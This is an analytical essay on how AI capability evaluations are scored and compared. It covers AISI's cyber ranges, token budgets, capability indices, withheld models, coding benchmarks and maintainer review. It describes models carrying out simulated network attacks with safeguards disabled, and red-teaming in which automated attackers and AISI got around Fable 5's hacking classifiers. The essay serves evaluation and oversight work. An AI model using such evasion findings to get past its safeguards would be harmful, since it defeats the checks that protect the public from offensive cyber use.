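Long attacks are also harder than long single tasks. AISI's set of separate hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert eight to twelve hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with 2.5 million tokens per task. It completed a range that would take an expert about 20 hours in at most 6 out of 10 attempts, with a token budget 40 times as large.

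### Three ways to score The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over. The network has around 20 machines on four subnets, according to the news site The Decoder, and the model starts without any passwords. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones.

A range like this yields three measures: the average number of steps completed, the furthest point reached in any run, and the number of runs that complete the whole attack. These are the results AISI published in April 2026, from ten runs per model with up to 100 million tokens each:

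| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Best run | fewer than 32 steps | all 32 steps |
| Full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview completed about 38% more steps than Opus 4.6 on average. It also completed all the steps in at least one run, which Opus 4.6 never did. The gap between their best runs could be small or large, because Opus 4.6's best run may have stopped anywhere from step 16 to step 31.

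Mythos Preview's runs were also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Ten runs with an average of 22 steps make about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. This comparison slightly favors Opus 4.6, because only its average includes its best runs. Still, much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs.

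A small gain in reliability at each step can sharply increase the number of full completions, because one failure anywhere in the chain is enough to stop a run. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its runs, and one at 98.4% would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but the same effect makes full completions jump when the average number of steps completed rises only modestly.

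Each measure has a weakness. The average number of steps weights every step equally, so completing 22 of 32 steps doesn't mean the model did 69% of the 20 hours of work. The best run shows what is possible, but it depends heavily on luck. The number of full completions is closest to what an attacker cares about, but it gives no credit for a run that fails at the last step, and ten runs are too few to measure it precisely.

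### A newer checkpoint and a second range

In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the increase from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, but the newer checkpoint also finished a range that the earlier one had never completed.

That range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office computers. AISI warned that this failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment, since the model never reached any. The same applies to any chain of steps, because a model that fails early isn't tested on the skills the later steps require.

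AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also changed. Its first report gave 2 completions in 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, while its May post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the difference. The later figure is the better one to use, and it puts GPT-5.5 level with the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and three completions behind the newer one. Anyone comparing the two companies' models therefore needs to specify which checkpoint they mean.

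### Steps against tokens

AISI also charts the average number of steps a model completes as it uses more tokens. Each model has its own line, with a shaded band from its worst run to its best. The band is not a confidence interval, and it usually gets wider with more runs, not narrower.

The lines can also mislead at 10 million tokens, where the number of runs drops for several models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has 15 runs up to that point and five beyond it. A single run can't lose steps it has already completed, but the average can rise or fall where runs drop out, even if the model makes no progress at that moment.

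According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the May version of the chart has a logarithmic token axis. The distance from 10 million to 100 million tokens looks the same as the distance from 1 million to 10 million, although it represents ten times as many tokens. If the line on such a chart is straight and rising, each additional step takes more tokens than the one before.

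Mythos Preview was still completing further steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have kept going. A result at a fixed budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger one, because runs that finished within the limit would still have finished, and some that were cut off might have finished too.

Low token limits affect results on long attacks most. AISI notes that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded zero completions for every model. The effect is smaller on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, because only about 8% of them required more than 10 million tokens, as The Decoder reports.

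The lower bound applies only to the runs AISI observed, on this range and with this harness. The model's true completion rate could still be lower than 3 in 10 because of chance. More tokens would probably raise the score on The Last Ones, but stronger network defences could reduce the score by more than the extra tokens raised it.

A lower bound for each model doesn't give a lower bound for the gap between them, because extra tokens might let the weaker model catch up. So far, though, AISI has found that recent models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so low token limits probably make new models look less impressive than they are.

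AISI still deliberately uses a low token limit for one measurement. It calculates time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. A low limit can therefore be useful for tracking progress, but the result doesn't show the most a model can do.

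### Zero Energy

By the time Mythos Preview finished both ranges, AISI was already building harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the results on its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, no deliberately planted weaknesses.

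The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections, including separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that watches individual computers for attacks. The model started with a connection to the network but no domain passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems.

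| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

"Completed" here means that the run wasn't interrupted. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving out interrupted runs can inflate a score if the worst runs are the most likely to be interrupted. Here it makes little difference, since counting the missing run as a failure would still give 11 of 12.

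A failure is harder to interpret when the network has no planted route. The Last Ones had a known solution, so a perfect attacker could score 100%, but nobody knew beforehand whether any attack on Zero Energy would work. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the Zero Energy test, its failures might have meant that the network was secure. The Astra models' successes show that it wasn't, at least as AISI had configured it.

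The models also had no intended solution to recall. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the models certainly drew on general security knowledge from their training.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so completion counts can't separate them, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically took a little over a third as long as the other and cost about 40% as much. Constantin's headline figure of five hours comes from a GPT-6.2 Astra run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long, so the headline figure, like any best-run score, makes the model look faster than it typically is.

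Zero Energy also shows how much a token limit can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least six of its 12 runs used that many or more. If the limit had been 70 million and the model had worked the same way, it would have succeeded in at most six runs instead of all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is also a lower bound, because a higher token limit might have raised it.

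### What AISI's caveats change

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results show what the models can do when nothing makes them refuse. That is the right test of how dangerous a stolen or jailbroken model could be, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

AISI intended the models to break into the machines that face the outside world before they could reach protected internal services, but a configuration error in the range's router let them skip that step. The runs therefore provide little evidence about getting through a network's outer layer. They are still evidence about the inner layers, which the models had to defeat anyway. All three models faced the same range, so the error doesn't obviously explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, unless only the Astra models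 noticed it. Real networks also contain configuration errors, and finding them is part of attacking a network.

Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the test easier than attacking a fully protected and updated network, though the published results don't show whether either one changed the outcome of any run. To succeed, a model only had to recover one administrator's credential, and it didn't have to find or steal any research data.

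Other differences from a real company could make the result overstate or understate what a model could do against one. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, so the result may not carry over to cloud-based networks. But it also has no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that often make a company easier to attack. AISI adds that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on these results.

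### Nobody was fighting back

All three ranges lack a team of defenders, which is their most important omission. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, models also weren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

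AISI said then that it would build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but it has no security team, and no human or AI responds to an attack. The Astra results therefore extend AISI's April conclusion to a network with much stronger built-in security, but not to one where defenders investigate alerts and shut the attacker out.

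When a simulated network has no defenders, a model usually loses only time and tokens if an attempt fails. It can act conspicuously and keep trying new approaches until one works. If defenders were present, any failed attempt might end the attack. This probably matters most for results at the largest token budgets, where models make their last gains by persisting for many hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would then escape them about 45% of the time, and one of GPT-6 Astra's median length about 11% of the time. Even with identical scores on the undefended range, two such models would have very different success rates against defenders. The real hourly chance could be much higher or lower, and a model might work more quietly or more slowly in response to monitoring. Nobody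 can calculate the success rate against defenders from these results, so measuring it would require a range with defenders.

### One network or several

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times, always on the same network. It succeeded every time, which shows that it can solve that network very consistently but is much weaker evidence of how many other networks of similar strength it could break into.

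This also makes the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra look as abrupt as possible. If one obstacle stops the older model every time and the newer model always gets past it, the score goes from 0% to 100%, whether the underlying improvement was large or small.

CyScenarioBench, from Irregular, shows more gradual improvement. Each of its ten scenarios is a multi-stage attack in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 27% and GPT-6 Astra's was 59%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. As on The Last Ones, the best runs make the model look much more capable than the average does.

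With only ten scenarios, the standard error of the 32-point gap could be as large as 21 points. It is probably smaller, because both models faced the same scenarios and seem to have had several attempts at each. The gap alone is moderate evidence that Astra is better at long attacks. The evidence is strong when combined with the results on Zero Energy, where the same two models were even further apart, because the two organisations built their tests separately.

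GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record on Zero Energy but failed against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. These results are consistent because Zero Energy was only partly hardened. Some of its protections were switched off, and it had a router that let the models skip the outer defences.

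## Comparing a withheld model with public ones

Other people ran Terminal-Bench on GPT-5.5 and got lower scores than OpenAI had reported, which made OpenAI's score look high. Outsiders needed Anthropic's permission to check its April 2026 scores for Mythos Preview in the same way. Anthropic also chose which results to publish and which models to compare. In its CyberGym and Firefox results, for instance, it compared Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models.

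Other problems with the comparison are harder to spot. Outside testers may have had a different checkpoint from the one partners use. The developer may have switched off safeguards that ordinary customers will face. Charts of progress over time place the withheld model at its announcement date and other models at their public release dates.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model, and who tested it

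Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In tests, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. This skill could help defenders repair software but could also help attackers, so Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work, in a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require this restriction.

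*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) reports that about 50 organisations got access to the withheld model, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. METR, Epoch AI and some government organisations also tested it before the announcement. However, the outside testers' hacking results in Anthropic's system card come from an early snapshot of the model.

Schneier and Lie think Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they complain that the public saw only a "highlight reel". Anthropic described many flaws that the model found, but not how often it reported a flaw in sound code. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much skilled human work each success required. Schneier and Lie want independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

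### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Models from different companies have rarely taken all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by using a method from school exams, which can compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from many published scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

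In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. So if one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, the index rates them as equally capable. This works only if enough other models have taken both tests, because their scores show how hard each test is relative to the other.

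The formula also shows why saturated tests are of little use. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that scores follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. A 10-point gain in capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI by 47 percentage points, while the same gain from 165 to 175 raises it by only 1.4 points.

An index number has no meaning outside the index, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as the drawback of combining so many benchmarks in one measure. METR's time horizon, by contrast, is a length of human working time.

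### Reading "months ahead" off a trend

Analysts often convert a model's index score into a lead in time. They plot the leading models' scores against their release dates, fit a line, and find the date when the line reaches the new model's score. If the new model came out before that date, the difference is its lead. By Point Estimate's figures, the ECI trend rises by about 1.1 points a month, so a model eight points above the line would be roughly seven months ahead. If the trend instead rises by 1.5 points a month, the lead is about five months.

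The result also depends on whose models the line runs through. Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its line runs only through Anthropic's own models. On that chart, Point Estimate puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead. But a company's new model can far outperform its earlier ones while only catching up with a rival's. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, Mythos Preview scored far higher than Opus 4.6, but less than three points above the 95% that GPT-5.4 had reached in March.

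Point Estimate applied Epoch AI's method to the public scores, using a trend that included models from all companies. It estimated that Mythos Preview's general capability was about one month ahead of that trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised the estimate to two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

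Anthropic acknowledges that few benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely. It estimated that its trend line had become 1.86 to 4.3 times steeper, depending on where it split the line. In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a single jump rather than continuing acceleration.

### Two analyses of the same model's hacking skills

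| | Point Estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Tests | AISI's tests, CyberGym and a Microsoft benchmark | about fifteen benchmarks |
| How it combined them | median of separate trends | one index |
| Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | 0.75 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5.5's lead over the trend | 1.36 months | about 3 months |

Point Estimate converted each score p, as a fraction, into ln(p/(1−p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. It then fitted a separate trend to the best earlier scores on each test. It repeated the calculation many times with resampled data, each time taking the median lead across the tests. Even at the 90th percentile of these medians, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 4.8 months ahead. Point Estimate describes this as a sanity check rather than a formal meta-analysis.

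Epoch AI calculated a hacking version of its index, the Cyber-ECI, and compared models' scores with a trend that began in early 2025. The 90% confidence intervals for distance from the trend are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. These intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller than four months.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview comes from its having two checkpoints. AISI's April results, which Point Estimate used, are for an early checkpoint, and Epoch AI says Microsoft's results are too. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so Point Estimate described it correctly. The checkpoint that partners received on 7 April was much stronger, but AISI didn't publish results for it until May.

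Glasswing partners had the stronger version of the model from launch day, but because it was tested late, some readers thought the model had improved after launch. Shah (2026), for example, wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities a month after launch.

CyberGym was the only test Point Estimate used that Anthropic had run on the final version. It was nearly saturated, although Point Estimate considered it unsaturated and called it the strongest evidence against a large jump. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had crashed the program on 97.1% of the tasks, so most of its failures came from triggering the wrong flaw.

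A hidden ceiling like this can make a lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's April card lists CyberGym scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. On Point Estimate's converted scale, that improvement is about twice as large if the highest practical score is 87% rather than 100%. A lower ceiling would also make the earlier trend steeper, but by less, because older models scored further below it.

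Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out in May. Epoch AI included both in its index and attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to them, AISI's ranges and the smart-contract benchmark SCONE-bench. Most of the index measures how well models build exploits, which is where Mythos Preview improved most. Point Estimate's set leaned towards security puzzles, network attacks and known flaws. Microsoft's benchmark tests defence by asking models to write rules for detecting attacks.

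The two analyses' results also depend on how they combine their tests. Suppose seven tests put a model 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead. The median lead is 0.75 months, but the mean is about three months. The median understates the model's real lead if the five tests with small leads are saturated, while the mean overstates its overall lead if the other two tests measure one unusual skill.

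### What each analysis still supports

Point Estimate's comparison is still good evidence about the early checkpoint, and it shows that the two models were close on several kinds of hacking task. GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, so it might do better on the same budget, even where it does worse with the same number of tokens.

Epoch AI's analysis is better evidence about the version that partners used, but it shows Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits rather than in hacking as a whole. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and considers the model's advantage at that task much less clear.

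Some of the inputs to the index are also uneven:

- For ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of two results for each flaw, one of them from runs in which the harness could urge the model to keep going.
- SCONE-bench gives a model eight attempts at each contract, and Anthropic created the benchmark.
- A company with access to Mythos Preview, XBOW, supplied results from its own private benchmark, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm the details.
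- Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's three completions of the Cooling Tower range, because AISI hadn't published an average number of steps. Including them would probably have increased the lead.

The Cyber-ECI has since gained 34 hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using such indices to compare long-term progress in hacking with progress in other fields, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. These indices can still show a sudden jump by one model, and Epoch AI used the Cyber-ECI for this purpose in June.

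A jump above an old trend may also mean that the trend has changed. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both went well beyond that faster trend. AISI couldn't say whether they marked the start of a new one. If they did, "seven months ahead" would mean seven months at the old pace, and later models could match Mythos Preview in much less time than that.

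### Which date to use

Point Estimate warns that even the small lead it finds for Mythos Preview may come from the choice of dates. The paper dated Mythos Preview by the publication of its system card, but every other model by its general release. Companies often let a few customers use a model weeks before everyone else, so other models might also appear to be ahead of the trend if they were dated from that early access.

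On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly stronger model to the public as Claude Fable 5. A reader interested in what the public can use could therefore subtract about two months from Mythos Preview's lead. That would eliminate the lead that Point Estimate estimates for general capability, and reduce a seven-month lead to about five months. But Fable 5's safeguards block hacking tasks, so its release didn't give the public Mythos Preview's hacking skills. For those skills, the right date is when an equally strong model without those blocks became available.

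A reader who wants to know when the ability first existed needs a date earlier than the announcement, because Anthropic was already using a version of Mythos Preview internally six weeks before. A fair comparison would also need internal-use dates for every other model, and companies rarely publish them.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Fable 5 is for everyone, and adds classifiers, programs that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model, or building frontier AI. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. These are scores from the joint system card that Anthropic published in June 2026:

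| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 77.8% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | – | 82.7% |
| CyberGym | 83.8% | – | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| ExploitBench, capabilities reached | 78% | – | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 88.4% | – | 70.8% | 8.8% |

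Anthropic ran Mythos 5's hacking tests with all safeguards off and published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5, which has the same weights. Fable 5's classifiers reacted in every hacking test Anthropic tried, including 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, so Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tests. On the Firefox test, an approved partner using Mythos 5 would therefore get a working exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with roughly 9% for an ordinary customer using Fable 5.

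The size of that gap depends partly on the test. The test has 250 attempts, but in April Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. On CyberGym, the gap is less than six points. The classifiers therefore remove more or less hacking ability depending on which skill the benchmark measures.

On the two SWE-bench tests, the classifiers make almost no difference to the scores. On Terminal-Bench, 93 of Fable 5's 445 attempts (20.9%) triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished them. The score fell by only 3.7 points, or about 16 attempts, because Opus 4.8 can solve most of these tasks too.

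A programmer using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API could get worse results, because by default the API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. If every attempt with a refusal counted as a failure, Fable 5 could score at most 79.1% on Terminal-Bench. The classifiers also block some harmless coding work, such as rebuilding a program by observing how it behaves. ProgramBench tests this, so Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score for it.

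### What safeguards change about the risk

A score measured with the safeguards off describes what an approved partner, or someone who stole the weights, could do with the model. For an ordinary customer, that also depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around.

Anthropic tested the models' safeguards separately. It used hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. With each model's normal safeguards on, an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They succeeded on two tasks, and nobody found a method that worked across most tasks.

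More skilled testers made faster progress. Within a few hours, AISI found a way to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not yet get it to carry out a long attack reliably. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. These results apply to one version of the safeguards, so they can go out of date once Anthropic updates the classifiers or someone publishes a new way to get around them.

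Safeguards can also affect comparisons with rivals' models. Anthropic reported ExploitBench scores of 78% for Mythos 5 and 34% for GPT-5.5, but warned that scores measured with safeguards off may not be comparable with leaderboard scores for models as companies deploy them. A comparison is fairest when both models have their safeguards off, to measure their abilities, or both have them on, to measure what customers can do with the products.

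### Could small open models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, argued that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Schneier and Lie cite this as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. If anyone can do the same with a free model, withholding Mythos Preview gives little protection.

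AISLE gave eight models the relevant piece of code for two of the flaws. All eight recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, a common type of error. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, even though AISLE's question hinted at which calculation to look at. Mythos Preview had started with a whole project and a general request to find a flaw.

A test by Semgrep, another security company, suggests that the hints mattered. Semgrep gave several open and frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed the models to the exact function.

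AISLE reasonably replies that small models are cheap enough for a program to split a large project into pieces and ask a model about each one, so nobody would need to know where to look. AISLE later used such a system to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheaper models, but it didn't report rediscovering the one in OpenBSD.

The reply works only if the models rarely raise false alarms. Suppose ten of a project's 10,000 functions have a flaw, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 5% of the sound ones. It will report nine real flaws and about 500 false ones, so someone must check more than 50 reports for each real flaw. To measure false alarms, a test should include repaired versions of the flawed code. Schneier and Lie point out that other researchers have found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also tend to report flaws in repaired code.

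Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to the real task. The model gets an up-to-date open-source program and a place to feed in data. It has to find a flaw without any hints and exploit it as far as it can. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash on 76.7% of about 830 targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, a public model. Mythos Preview got at least as far as writing to memory it shouldn't be able to change on 31.1%, compared with 18.2% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was fairly close at finding flaws and further behind at exploiting them, which fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But the benchmark is private, so outsiders can't rerun it, and Opus 4.8 is much larger than the models in AISLE's argument.

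AISLE also asked the models it tested only to reason about exploits, not to build working ones, so its results are weak evidence against the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploitation. They do show that withholding one model doesn't prevent public models from finding the same vulnerabilities once someone has narrowed down where to search.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI had no published scores. In late July, according to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Without benchmark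 results, nobody outside the companies can place these models on an index or say how many months ahead they are. Any ranking of the two companies by their public models may also be out of date or wrong.

Outside testers can see more than the public, but their access has limits. METR tried a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR needed harder tasks to find the limit of its abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

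AISI had access to early checkpoints of Mythos 5, as it previously had to an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The Mythos 5 checkpoints matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, completing it in 6 of 10 attempts, but never completed Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had completed three times. The Cooling Tower result could be due to chance, a weakness of the early checkpoints, or a real difference between the models. AISI would have to test the final version to find out.

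Since then, both companies have begun to let evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays.

With enough access, an embedded evaluator can check which checkpoint a score belongs to, whether the safeguards were on, which results the company left out, and whether it has a stronger model. But readers may still not see the evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't recalculate METR's published estimate.

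## What coding scores say about software work

A model solves a SWE-bench task if its code change passes the hidden tests. Those tests leave out much of a programmer's job, such as working out what a vague request means, writing code that colleagues can read and that fits the rest of the project, answering reviewers' objections, and fixing what breaks months later.

Benchmark instructions are also far more detailed than most real requests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) contrasts a SWE-bench Pro instruction of about 6,000 characters, which includes about 39 names from the code, with a realistic chat message of 639 characters that includes none. The long instruction is to use Google Books as an extra source of book data, and to log a warning and add nothing if a search returns more than one book. With a short message, the model would have to notice that case and decide how to handle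 it.

Senior SWE-Bench gives models their tasks in short messages, and it counts a task as solved only if the code passes the tests and meets minimum standards for bloat, project conventions and taste. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 16.0%. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's tests. Vaguer requests and stricter grading may not explain the whole difference, because Snorkel AI also picked hard problems for Senior SWE-Bench, such as bugs that programmers had to track down by running the software.

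### Would maintainers accept the code?

Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

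METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68%, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad.

On average, the models passed the hidden tests on about 56% of the tasks, but maintainers accepted their changes on only about 21%. Of the changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted a little over a third, compared with 68% of the human fixes. Dividing the models' 21% acceptance rate by 68%, to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, raises it to about 31%. METR puts the remaining gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate at 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7.

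The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 fixes. The true rate could be from about 54% to 81%, which would put the gap between 17 and 30 points, a large difference even at the low end.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard, so two models with similar SWE-bench scores may leave reviewers with different amounts of work.

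METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on the other 31 changes, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected good code. OpenAI's audit found faults in most of the tasks that o3 often failed. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a change can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, and METR looked at only three projects.

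Subtracting 24 points from Mythos Preview's 93.9% would be a mistake, because the study's models are much older and each had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also found that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. When the analysis included only models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

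Acceptance is an imperfect measure too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier dealings with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. METR avoided this problem by hiding who wrote the code. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

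### Grading for acceptability

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build maintainers' judgement into the grading. For the AI company Cognition, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

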